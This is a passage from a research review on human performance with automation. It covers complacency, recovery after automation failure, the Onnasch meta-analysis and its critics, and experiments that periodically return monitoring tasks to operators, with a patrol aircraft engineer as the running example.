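- The system chose and carried out its choice once he agreed.
- The system chose and acted unless he vetoed it.
- The system did everything.

When the expert system failed and participants had to decide alone, they took longer than people who had worked without the system. This slowness was associated with lower situation awareness. Participants still perceived the basic information but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

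Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that the greatest loss in the experiment occurred in the group whose system acted once the participant agreed, not in the group whose system did everything. Having to consent evidently didn't make people think the decision through. This complicates the case for intermediate levels of automation, which keep the operator partly involved and which the experiment is often cited to support. On the patrol aircraft, software that asked the engineer to approve each adjustment might leave him no better prepared than software that made the adjustments without asking.

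Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, described a larger comparison of ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Thirty students eliminated coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for boxes they eliminated and received penalties for boxes that got through, and there were always too many to eliminate them all. The task had four parts: monitoring the screen, generating possible strategies, selecting one and carrying it out. The levels differed in whether the student, the computer or both did each part.

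In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer handed full control to the student three times, at random moments, for one minute each. In the other two, the screen froze three times and the student answered questions about the situation. Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. But after a handover, they recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been using a level of automation that lined up boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley thought these students were concentrating on boxes further down the queue and neglecting the present situation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) seems to report the same experiment. It concludes that people benefit most from automated execution while the automation works, but recover worst after losing it.

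As in the navigation experiment, the level of automation affected only how well people understood the situation, not what they perceived or could predict. But this time the effect was reversed, and students understood more when the computer selected the strategy or helped select it than when they worked manually. Workload is the likely reason, since students working manually had so many boxes to deal with that they had little time to think about priorities.

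Students at one of the levels of automation that queued boxes in advance were among the worst at recovering, even though their understanding was among the best. Measuring situation awareness therefore cannot safely replace measuring performance after a failure. The handovers in this experiment were more like a brief return of control than a silent failure, yet the students still needed time to adjust.

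### Following a wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues trained their participants for much longer than most experimenters do. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students spent one session of up to four and a half hours learning to run a space capsule's simulated life-support system, and passed a test on it. On the second day they worked through five 40-minute blocks. An alarm signalled every fault, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and keep the oxygen supply and the other systems stable for the minute the repair took.

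A control group worked by hand throughout. The other three groups had an automated aid in the middle three blocks. One version of the aid diagnosed the fault, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third also carried them out if the student agreed. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth block.

Between 36% and 50% of the students in each aided group accepted it. The version of the aid made no detectable difference. In the control group, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't especially hard to identify.

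Of the 18 aided students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas students who rejected the diagnosis slowed down when the readings contradicted it. A measure of complacency that counts only glances would therefore miss these 11 students.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and four could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Manzey and colleagues call this last pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". It fits the account of wandering minds better than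 the idea that people knowingly defer to a machine, but their evidence for it consists of four people in this experiment and an inference from viewing times in the other.

The same experiment tested an alternative to returning control. Half of the students had already met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never known the aid to fail. The early failure also reduced their trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking hardly declined even after their trust had returned, and they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group. Demonstrating a failure during training may therefore do some of what periodic return is meant to do, without adding workload during the patrol. But the session lasted two hours at most, and nobody knows whether the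 effect would last through a year without failures.

### Automation that acts

Returning diagnosis to operators is different from returning the controls. In the last block of the first life-support experiment, everyone worked by hand again. Compared with the first block, students who had used either of the less automated aids kept the oxygen within limits better, while students whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse. All the aided groups identified causes at least as well as before. After two hours of help, students had become worse only at the actions their aid had carried out for them, and the statistical evidence for even that decline was modest.

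The researchers cautiously describe this as a sign of declining skill. Since the other students were still learning, it may be better to say that the most heavily aided group missed two hours of practice. The engineer with twenty years' experience would learn little from two more hours, so the experiment can't show how fast he would lose what he already knows.

An earlier experiment with nearly the same task had the opposite result. Lorenz and colleagues found in 2002 that people handled the return to manual work better after using an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it. According to Manzey and colleagues, these participants had spent more time checking the diagnoses. The aid waited for a fixed period before acting, so they had nothing to do but check. In the later experiment, participants could confirm the diagnosis at once, and those with the most automated aid did so fastest,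 after about 21 seconds instead of 28. So a small feature of the interface may determine whether automated action leaves people better or worse informed.

In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), Monica Tatasciore and colleagues had participants work in a simulated submarine control room. Participants tracked surrounding vessels, classified each one, marked its closest point of approach and ordered a dive when necessary. One group had no automation, a second had automation that recommended classifications, and a third had automation that carried them out. Late in the task, the automation got a classification wrong.

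Participants whose automation acted for them were less likely to notice the error than those who received recommendations. Immediately afterwards, they also classified vessels less accurately than the unaided group, who had never had automation. Surprisingly, though, their situation awareness, work on other tasks and later manual performance were no worse than the unaided group's. The participants who received recommendations did worse on their other tasks, perhaps because they had to read and judge each recommendation. The main reason to return classification to a submarine crew at intervals would therefore be to help them catch errors, since the participants could do the work well once they knew they had to.

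Kerstholt and Passenier obtained a different result with thirty maritime students in 2000. Gawron reports that the students diagnosed disturbances in a ship's systems with one of two aids. One aid required them to enter values from the affected systems, and the other diagnosed the problem automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic aid took more incorrect actions. When the experimenters removed the aids, students who had entered the values approached the problem in a more structured way. Entering a reading is a much smaller task than taking back full control. If it is enough to keep someone thinking about the system, a crew could do it even when they were too busy to take over the engines.

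### Disengagement and fatigue in the eyes

Experimenters usually learn that someone was out of the loop only after that person has missed something. The 2026 eye-movement experiment by Ficarella and colleagues tried to detect the problem before a miss, and it also separated the effect of long gaps between events from the effect of time on watch. Each time the autopilot made a significant change, volunteers had to judge whether it went in the same direction as the previous one, so they always had to remember the last change.

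After a long gap between changes, volunteers moved their eyes less often and fixated for longer. Later in the session, they blinked more often and for longer, and their fixations became shorter. These opposite effects on fixation length are the best evidence for two separate processes. Eyelids also seemed to droop more with time on task, but that result became uncertain when the analysis allowed for individual differences.

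The effect on performance was small. Based on the fitted slope, volunteers responded about a quarter of a second later after the longest gap than after the shortest. Accuracy stayed at about 90%, and responses did not slow during the session. A program that used the preceding eye movements to predict whether a response would be slow or fast was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eye movements therefore carry some information about disengagement, but these predictions are far too inaccurate for deciding when an aircraft should return control of the engines to the engineer.

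### What the designs cannot show

Failures in the laboratory come far more often than failures in service.

| Experiment | Time under automation | How often the automation failed or handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Kessel and Wickens | Trials of 150 seconds, over three or six days | About every 30 seconds |
| Kaber and Endsley, failure trials | 20 minutes | About every 3 minutes |
| Onnasch and colleagues | 30 minutes | Every 2 to 10 minutes |
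| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 2 hours | Once |

Laboratory results are probably too optimistic because the automation fails so often in the experiments. If one wrong diagnosis at the start of a session is enough to keep students checking for two hours, then participants who have already seen several failures are on guard, and their performance is a poor guide to how they would handle a first failure. Participants also know they are in an experiment and expect something to go wrong eventually, whereas an engineer on his three-hundredth uneventful patrol does not.

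Using students could bias the results in either direction. Most have had between ten minutes and a few hours of practice, so they may miss a fault that an experienced engineer would catch because they don't yet know what a normal gauge reading looks like. But an engineer has had years to learn that the software is nearly always right, and may check it less carefully as a result. A student who has practised for an hour also has almost no skill to lose, so none of these experiments can measure skill decay. Manzey and colleagues warn that the weak effects they found on manual performance may understate what happens over months and years of real work.

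Experiments in which failures were as rare as they are in service would need far more people. Suppose that half of the operators who only watch would miss a single silent failure, and that a spell of manual control would cut this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a benefit at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need roughly ninety operators in each group and could use each only once. The alarm and life-support experiments had 13 or 14 students per group, except for the second life-support experiment, which had 22. Experimenters who work with military crews can rarely get 180 crew members, so they have to choose between making the automation fail unrealistically often and accepting that they could easily overlook a remedy that works.

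## Pooled results and the dispute over expert operators

Pooling experiments is one way to cope with small samples. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that statistically combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They tested what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. On this view, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it functions, but makes the losses greater when it fails.

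Most of the participants were students. Two researchers who study nuclear control rooms have since argued that the effect doesn't carry over to experts in realistic work. If they are right, trained military crews may barely have the problem that periodic return of control is meant to remedy.

### Turning experiments into ranks

Onnasch and her co-authors divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They ranked manual work at zero and counted software as more automated if it worked at a later stage, did more within a stage, or covered more stages. On the patrol aircraft, software that recommends opening the oil cooler ranks above software that only diagnoses overheating, and software that opens the cooler itself ranks above both.

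They then sorted each experiment's measurements into broad outcomes. Return-to-manual performance covered only cases where the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task. They counted overlooking a failure or following wrong advice as a loss of situation awareness. The engineer who misses a silent fault would therefore appear mostly under situation awareness.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used only the order of the conditions. A condition got a better rank than another only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise the two tied. For each experiment they then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two sets of ranks. Their values match the version that corrects for ties:

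τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*A* × *P*)

*C* is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one did better, and *D* the number in which it did worse. *A* is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and *P* the number that differ in performance rank. If more automation always goes with worse performance, τ is −1.

Suppose that three experimenters measure how long engineers take to bring the oil temperature down after the software breaks down:

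| | Study A | Study B | Study C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software had diagnosed | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Software had recommended | 60 s | 60 s | 90 s |
| Software had acted | 120 s | 64 s | 120 s |
| Engineers tested | 60 | 600 | 6 |
| Significant differences | Acting worse than the other two | Acting worse than the other two | None |
| τ | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0 |

In study A, diagnosing and recommending tie for the best rank. One of the three pairs is tied and the other two count against automation, so τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82. Study B also scores −0.82, although its engineers lost four seconds, compared with a minute in study A. Study C shows a steep trend, but with only six engineers it is not significant, so all the conditions count as tied. The formula then gives 0/0, which the meta-analysis records as 0.

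The average for the three studies is −0.54, with each study counting equally. The method preserves the order of the conditions but loses the size of the effect and the number of participants. It also can't distinguish an experiment in which there was no effect from one too small to detect one, which matters a great deal for research on experts.

### What the pooled experiments found

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | With more automation |
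|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, worse in 1, no relation in 3 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, better in 1, little or no relation in 3 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, higher in 2, no relation in 4 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse in 5, better in 2, no relation in 4 |

An average of −0.34 means that the more automated conditions tended to rank lower on performance after a breakdown. It does not measure how much lower, so it does not mean that performance falls by a third.

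The benefit while the automation works is well supported, but the evidence for the losses is thinner. Onnasch and her co-authors tested only for effects in the predicted direction, which gave p = .03 for return-to-manual performance and about .05 for situation awareness. Two-sided tests would give roughly .06 and .10. The one-sided tests are legitimate, since there were good reasons to expect a loss, but a slightly less favorable set of experiments might not have produced these results. The evidence on workload is weaker than the p = .056 in the published table suggests, because the test statistic printed beside it (−1.28, from twelve experiments) corresponds to about .11.

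The meta-analysis compared degrees of automation, not schedules for returning control. It therefore bears on the problem and leaves the remedy untested.

### From informing to acting

Onnasch and her co-authors also claimed that the losses grow sharply once software goes beyond informing the operator and starts to choose or carry out actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average τ for return-to-manual performance was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. They attributed this to people retaining a better understanding of the situation when they choose an action themselves. They recommended keeping operators involved in deciding and acting wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. They did not consider medium automation a safe compromise, because each step up seemed to add some risk.

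The −0.90 is much less reliable than it appears. Only two of the six experiments have a value for return-to-manual performance in the published table (−0.82 and −1), and the same three researchers, Juliane Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, ran both. In one of them, the life-support experiment, only the students whose aid had carried out the actions got worse. If anything, this suggests that the boundary lies between recommending actions and carrying them out, one step later than the meta-analysis places it. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing the other results.

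Better evidence came later from *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), in which 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student judged whether they would come too close. For the other half, the automation prevented these conflicts by moving one of the aircraft. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students with the highlighting aid resolved the missed conflicts faster than the other students.

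This result is firmer than the −0.90 from the pair of experiments, because each group had 102 students. It is also closer to the problem engineers face, since nothing warned the students that the automation had missed a conflict until the aircraft were already too close. The measured time includes both noticing the conflict and dealing with it, so the advantage could come from either. The students with the highlighting aid also judged conflicts throughout the session, whereas the others had little reason to. That constant practice may explain why automation that informs does less harm than automation that acts.

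In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people responded faster in a monitoring task when a computer found and identified the target but left weapon release to them than when it did everything. Both forms of automation reduced tracking error compared with manual work. This suggests that a crew can keep the decision to fire and still get some of the benefits of automation, though response time in a monitoring task does not measure recovery after a failure.

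*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), another air traffic experiment, suggests that keeping an informing aid alongside one that acts helps if the acting automation fails while the informing aid still works, but can do harm if both fail. On the patrol aircraft, a faulty temperature sensor could cause both aids to fail at once. The engineer would then see no highlighted warning and might take this as confirmation that the engine was healthy.

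### Kaber's defence of levels, and the reply

David Kaber, whose experiments with Endsley are among those in the meta-analysis, reviewed the levels-of-automation approach in 2018. He conceded that individual experiments gave inconsistent results and that models based on human information processing might not describe what operators do in complex systems. But he wanted researchers to refine the models rather than abandon them. He argued that the levels helped designers and that nobody had proposed anything better, and he cited the car industry's adoption of levels of driving automation as a sign of their usefulness.

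Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that the lack of a replacement doesn't justify keeping it. They doubted that finer levels would help, because such predictions need large amounts of data on human performance in each new setting, and they quoted a 1985 warning that these data would probably never exist. They also reported that several airlines had dropped their rigid definitions of automation levels because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked by level. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

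These examples count against levels as a design tool or an operating policy, but they have less bearing on the lumberjack effect. An airline can have good reason to stop numbering its automation modes, and its pilots can still struggle more with a failure when the failed system had been doing more for them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

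Jamieson and Skraaning's more serious objection concerned who had taken part. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students:

| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military personnel new to the task | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Active-duty personnel, futuristic scenarios | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
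| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots in a full simulator | +1 | No value | No value |

Jamieson and Skraaning saw little evidence to support predictions about complex work. They suggested that removing the experiments on complex work would probably make the model look better as a model of simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. The meta-analysts found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but they had so few studies of experts that they were very unlikely to detect such an effect.

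But the table is also poor evidence that experts are immune. Only one of the four experiments has a value for return-to-manual performance. Calhoun and colleagues tested six people, and Cummings and Mitchell had three at each level of automation. With samples this small, the ranking method scores almost any effect of ordinary size as zero. In both experiments, and in the one with air traffic controllers, people did somewhat worse with more automation or unreliable automation (p = .16, .07 and .14). These trends are weak evidence for the lumberjack effect, but the ranking recorded them as zeros.

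In their introduction, the meta-analysts cite Sarter and Schroeder's pilots as an example of the full trade-off, with better performance when the automation worked and worse when it failed. Their table includes only the benefit, which leaves blanks in the last row of Jamieson and Skraaning's extract. The extract therefore omits the half of that experiment that most directly contradicts Jamieson and Skraaning.

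### Eight crews in a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported their own data from eight licensed three-person crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews carried out test procedures on a pressure relief system without automation and with three degrees of support from computerised procedure software. In each scenario, a valve failed to close. Contrary to the lumberjack effect, situation awareness rose with more automation. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

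Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the fault was in the valve when it should have been in the procedure software, which kept working. There is no obvious reason why software that helps a crew through a fault should make them worse at handling it. This seems to be the defenders' best point. Broken valves are realistic enough, but the engineer's trouble starts when the software misses the fault, and the nuclear crews never faced that.

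The measure of situation awareness is also doubtful. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators also had time to work out what had happened before they gave their ratings. The higher scores may show only that the software had directed operators' attention to the right readings.

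Wickens and colleagues also questioned the sample size. If high automation slowed a crew's response by 30 seconds on average, and this slowdown varied between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, a test on eight crews, each compared with itself, would detect it only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would require 34 crews. The small sample is a poor explanation for the rise in situation awareness, though, because a small sample normally hides an effect instead of producing a significant one in the opposite direction. Their challenge to that result therefore has to rest on their objection to the measure.

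Another objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these ratings because performance had not changed, but Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more weight. The ratings show that licensed operators expected trouble from more automation. But people can misjudge the automation they work with, as the students who underrated their best alarm did, so the ratings are weaker evidence that the trouble was real.

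In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. They suspected that lumberjack effects outside the laboratory are trivially small, and saw no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative. A null result is informative if the experiment could have found an effect large enough to matter. An experiment with eight crews could have found a very large effect, so the null result gives some reason to doubt that software of this kind ruins an expert crew's response to a broken valve. It provides almost no evidence about a moderate loss, or about software that fails silently. Wickens and colleagues claim less than their title might suggest. They accept that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and call whether it applies to them an open question.

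### What carries over to trained crews

Some writers now assume that the lumberjack effect has been shown in experts. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, contrasts the untrained public with the people in earlier research and states that researchers established the effect "exclusively in trained operators". That is true only if an hour or two of laboratory practice counts as training. The experiments published in 2025 have not settled whether experts show the effect. The air traffic experiment used students, and Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, studied nuclear procedures again but concentrated on workload and trust, not recovery from a failure.

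Students at a screen and nuclear crews differ in more than expertise. The crews seem to have had no competing task, while the engineer on patrol has to attend to fuel and radio. Driving research suggests that competing tasks matter. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of pooled driving studies, situation awareness is lower under automation than in manual driving when drivers take up other tasks. The meta-analysis found no difference between experiments with one task and those with several, but only four had a single task, so it could easily have missed a difference.

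Good displays may also have protected the nuclear crews. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on automation that shows what it is doing and why. About half were military, mostly involving drones or support for ground troops. Transparent displays tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to the machine's proposals or supervised it actively. The review did not extend that conclusion to monitoring alone, which is most of what the engineer does.

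None of the 18 pooled experiments tested a qualified military crew on the system it operates. The military participants were new to the task or worked on imagined future systems. A commander can reasonably assume that a crew will lose something when software that acts for them fails, because the better student experiments suggest it and no evidence from experts convincingly contradicts it. But he shouldn't use the student results to estimate the size of the loss. An experienced engineer may be no quicker than a student to notice a fault, but recover far better once he knows about it. The best tasks for a trial of periodic return are those in which the software decides and acts alone, such as engine control on the patrol aircraft. If the engineer took back only the job of gathering readings, he still wouldn't be making the decisions that seem to keep people prepared.

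Regulators also need to know whether findings from novices hold for experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three baseline experiments and, after a workshop in March 2018, decided to check the findings with formerly licensed operators, using both a full-scale analogue simulator and a smaller digital one. *Novices as models of expert operators*, a paper from the same programme, notes that US rules already require plants to have simulators for operator tests and requalification. Licensed crews therefore already attend sessions in a realistic simulator. If several plants added one unannounced failure of the procedure software to those sessions, at different degrees of automation, they could reach 34 crews without recruiting anyone. Military squadrons that requalify their crews in simulators could do the same with a silent engine fault.

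## Experiments that hand a monitored task back at intervals

Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America tested the periodic return of control directly for the US Navy in the early 1990s. They found a large benefit, which shrank over the rest of the session. The cause is less clear, because the manual period changed several things at once for the people who had it, while the comparison group carried on as before.

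### Forty minutes automated, ten by hand, forty automated

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, describe a 90-minute experiment in which participants again tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while backing up the automation on the engine gauges. After 40 minutes, the three groups went different ways:

| Minutes | Everyone gets the gauges back | Only poor monitors get them back | Nobody gets them back |
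|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| 40–50 | Manual | Manual for those who had caught too few faults, automated for the rest | Automated |
| 50–90 | Automated | Automated | Automated |

The researchers call the schedule that applied to everyone "model-based" because it relies on a general model of when people monitor poorly, regardless of how a particular person is doing. They call the schedule that applied only to people who were monitoring poorly "performance-based". Participants on either schedule caught significantly more of the automation's failures after the manual period.

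The team had already published detection rates for what is probably the same experiment or an early version of it in the 1993 Navy collection edited by Morrison. Eighteen people who were not pilots took part, presumably six in each group. In the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35% of the faults that the automation missed. After the manual period, the two groups that had been eligible for it averaged about 62%. In another paper in the collection, Brian Hilburn and others on the team reported that in the first ten minutes after the automation resumed, the control group caught roughly 30% of the missed faults and the other two groups about 60%.

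In an earlier experiment, people who did all three tasks by hand caught just over 75% of the engine faults. If that rate applies here, automation lowered detection by about 40 percentage points, and ten minutes of manual control restored 27 of them, or about two thirds. The design guidelines in Morrison describe this as "restoring monitoring efficiency to the levels seen before allocation was initiated", which overstates the recovery if it means the level people reach by hand. For the flight engineer on patrol, the improvement would raise the chance of catching a single silent fault from about one in three to three in five. He would still miss it nearly two times in five, so a working alarm would help him more than the manual period.

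With only six people in each group, the size of the benefit is also uncertain. If individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, two groups of six would have to differ by about 26 points to reach significance at the 5% level. If manual control really added only 15 points, the difference would reach significance only when chance inflated it. The researchers' analysis was probably more sensitive than this simple comparison because they had several blocks of data from each person, but it is safer to treat the 27-point benefit as a rough estimate.

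The two schedules worked about equally well, but the comparison is not very informative because the two groups probably had nearly identical treatment. Hilburn and his colleagues report that participants on the performance-based schedule took the gauges back if they had caught fewer than 57% of the faults the automation missed. The average was about 35%, so most of them probably fell short. People selected for bad scores tend to improve afterwards anyway, because part of a bad score is bad luck. The model-based group is still useful for checking this, because its members were not selected by score and improved just as much.

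### What participants got back

The gauge task is a monitoring task even when a person does all of it, so "return to manual control" did not mean running an engine. Morrison describes the task as one in which "a button is pressed in response to a light or dial reading". During the manual period, participants watched the same gauges for the same faults and pressed the same kind of button as before, but they had to catch every fault instead of only those that the automation missed.

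So the experiment did not test the hands-on control that Bainbridge suggested. The participants adjusted nothing and had little opportunity to learn how the engine behaved. If the engineer takes back control of the oil cooler, he may therefore benefit more or less than they did. An arrangement closer to the experiment would leave the software in control of the cooler and switch off only the function that checks the gauges for faults.

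The experiment also measured only whether participants noticed a fault, not whether they could diagnose it or deal with it.

According to the broader claim in Morrison's guidelines, a manual period improved supervision of whichever task had been automated, including tracking and fuel management. The gains seemed larger for tasks like fuel management, in which the same change can call for different responses at different times. This would be better evidence for the engineer, because people control something by hand in tracking and fuel management. However, the guidelines cite a 1992 technical report that Hilburn and his three co-authors describe as an experiment in which only the gauges were ever automated. Three of those four people had also written the technical report. The report may cover more than one experiment, but because the two accounts conflict, the claim about tracking and fuel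 management is weak support for returning hands-on control.

### How long the benefit lasts and how often to repeat it

The gap between the groups narrowed over the rest of the session. According to the guidelines, detection declined after the manual period at about the same rate as it had at the beginning. Hilburn and his co-authors give preliminary results from another experiment in which monitoring stayed better for several ten-minute blocks after a return to manual control. That experiment had no control group, because all three groups were eligible for a return. Ten minutes of manual work therefore seems to help for at least ten minutes afterwards, and much of the benefit may be gone within 40.

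Parasuraman and his colleagues therefore tried returning the gauges to participants twice, for ten minutes each time, after 40 minutes and again after 70. Automation handled the gauges for the 20 minutes in between. A control group never took them back. Detection was significantly better after the returns than before them, and the researchers wrote that it might be possible to eliminate poor monitoring "for an indefinite period of time".

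That goes well beyond two returns in one sitting. The experiment also can't separate what the second return added from what was left of the first, because the control group had no returns. A third group with a single return would have shown the difference. The first one or two returns might also help partly because they are unusual. A crew that has taken back the gauges at ten past every hour for six months may be as inattentive during those ten minutes as during the rest of its work.

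The researchers suggested setting a required level of performance and using it to work out how often to return the task, with higher levels needing more frequent returns. A rough calculation is useful because the time spent on returns rises quickly with the required level. Suppose the detection rate starts at 62% after each return and falls linearly to 35% over 40 minutes, and each return lasts ten minutes.

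| Lowest acceptable detection rate | Automated time between returns | Share of the watch spent on manual work |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33 minutes | 23% |
| 50% | 18 minutes | 36% |
| 55% | 10 minutes | 49% |
| 60% | 3 minutes | 77% |

These figures assume that the benefit declines in a straight line and that every return works as well as the first. If the benefit drops quickly and then levels off, the figures for the stricter standards would be worse. Even under these assumptions, a crew that wanted to catch well over half of the silent faults would have to do the task by hand for much of the watch, and at some point the task is hardly worth automating. Preliminary results in Morrison also suggest that performance gets worse as the number of switches rises.

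A shorter manual period would be the easiest way to improve these numbers. If two minutes of manual work were as effective as ten, the engineer could keep detection above 50% while spending only a tenth of the watch on it. The single-return and double-return experiments both used ten-minute periods, so neither tested this.

### Pilots

Pilots seem to have less to gain from manual periods than non-pilots. In the team's work on automation without returns, eight pilots caught about 70% of engine faults by hand and about 55% of the faults that the automation missed, a drop of 15 points, compared with more than 40 for non-pilots. In a version of the 40-10-40 experiment with experienced pilots, those who took the gauges back did significantly better afterwards than those who did not. But if a manual period can at best return pilots to their own manual level, it can't raise their detection rate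 by much more than 15 points on average. This fits the possibility, raised by the dispute over expert operators, that trained people lose some performance under automation, but less than students do.

In a later experiment, reported in the conference volume *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn tested 24 pilots from Embry-Riddle University, ten of them instrument-rated, in a one-hour simulated flight. Tracking was difficult for the first 20 minutes, easy for the next 20 and difficult again for the last 20, to imitate take-off, cruise and landing. Automation monitored an engine display modelled on those in modern airliners, and pilots had to catch the automation's occasional failures.

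One group of eight pilots had help when the flying was hard and extra work when it was easy. An altitude hold handled half of the tracking in the first and last 20 minutes, and the pilots took back the engine display from minute 25 to minute 35. A second group had the same kinds of help and extra work at the opposite times, which the researchers called "clumsy automation". The remaining eight pilots had neither the help nor the extra work.

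The pilots on the well-timed schedule caught significantly more automation failures than the other two groups, and they kept this advantage in the last 20 minutes, when the engine display was automated again. The pilots on the clumsy schedule did no better than those with no schedule. The researchers concluded that adaptive automation works if its timing matches the pilot's workload and that bad timing cancels the benefit.

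Periodic return may not explain the result for the last 20 minutes, because the pilots on the well-timed schedule also had the altitude hold then. They had only half of the tracking to do, while the comparison pilots did all of it, and that alone might have helped them catch more engine failures. The fairest comparison would be of the two groups from minute 35 to minute 40, after the engine display had gone back to the automation and before the altitude hold came on again, but five minutes is probably too short for many failures to occur. Adding a group with the altitude hold but no return, and another with the return but no altitude hold, would have separated the two effects.

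The poor result for clumsy timing is just as hard to interpret. One of that group's returns came in the first 20 minutes of the flight. In the earlier experiments, monitoring deteriorated after about 20 minutes of automation, so these pilots took the display back before their monitoring would have declined much. Their other return came in the last 20 minutes, which left little time to show a benefit. High workload may be a bad time to return a task, but this group would probably have done badly regardless. This uncertainty matters for the flight engineer, who neglects his gauges because he is busy.

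### Time spent looking at the gauges

Experimenters can measure how well people detect automation failures only when the automation fails. In *Return to Manual Control After Monitoring Automated Systems*, Avril, Navarro and colleagues (2020) instead measured how long people looked at the automated task. Eighty students worked with a newer version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for 90 minutes. Some had automation throughout, and others had two manual sessions during that time. The researchers also varied the automation's reliability over four levels, including 0% and 100%. If each student took part in only one of the eight combinations, there were about ten students in each.

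Students spent more time looking at the automated task when the automation never worked than when it always did, with or without the manual sessions. The manual sessions also affected how long they looked. Measuring looking time usefully extends the Navy work to automation that never fails, where there are no failures to detect. Such automation is also closer to what crews normally have. At 0% reliability, the automation leaves the student with the whole job, so a manual session changes little except who is nominally responsible. Any effect of manual sessions in that condition would therefore be hard to explain by the amount of work.

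But looking time is a poor measure of detection. Suppose an engineer spends six seconds of every minute looking at the gauges, and each fault shows for ten seconds. If he takes a one-second glance every ten seconds, he sees every fault. If he takes one six-second look a minute, he sees only faults that begin during the look or in the ten seconds before it, a window of 16 seconds in every 60, or about 27% of the time. A manual period could therefore improve detection without changing looking time if it led people to look more often and more briefly. It could also lengthen their looks without improving detection.

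People can also look at a reading without taking it in, as several students in the life-support experiments by Manzey and his colleagues apparently did. An experiment that recorded when participants looked, as well as which faults they caught, could distinguish this from not looking at all. It could also show whether the improvement from 35% to 62% came from more frequent looks or more attentive ones. If more frequent looks explain all of the improvement, the simple sampling formula implies that participants looked about 1.8 times as often after the manual period. An eye tracker should easily detect a change that large.

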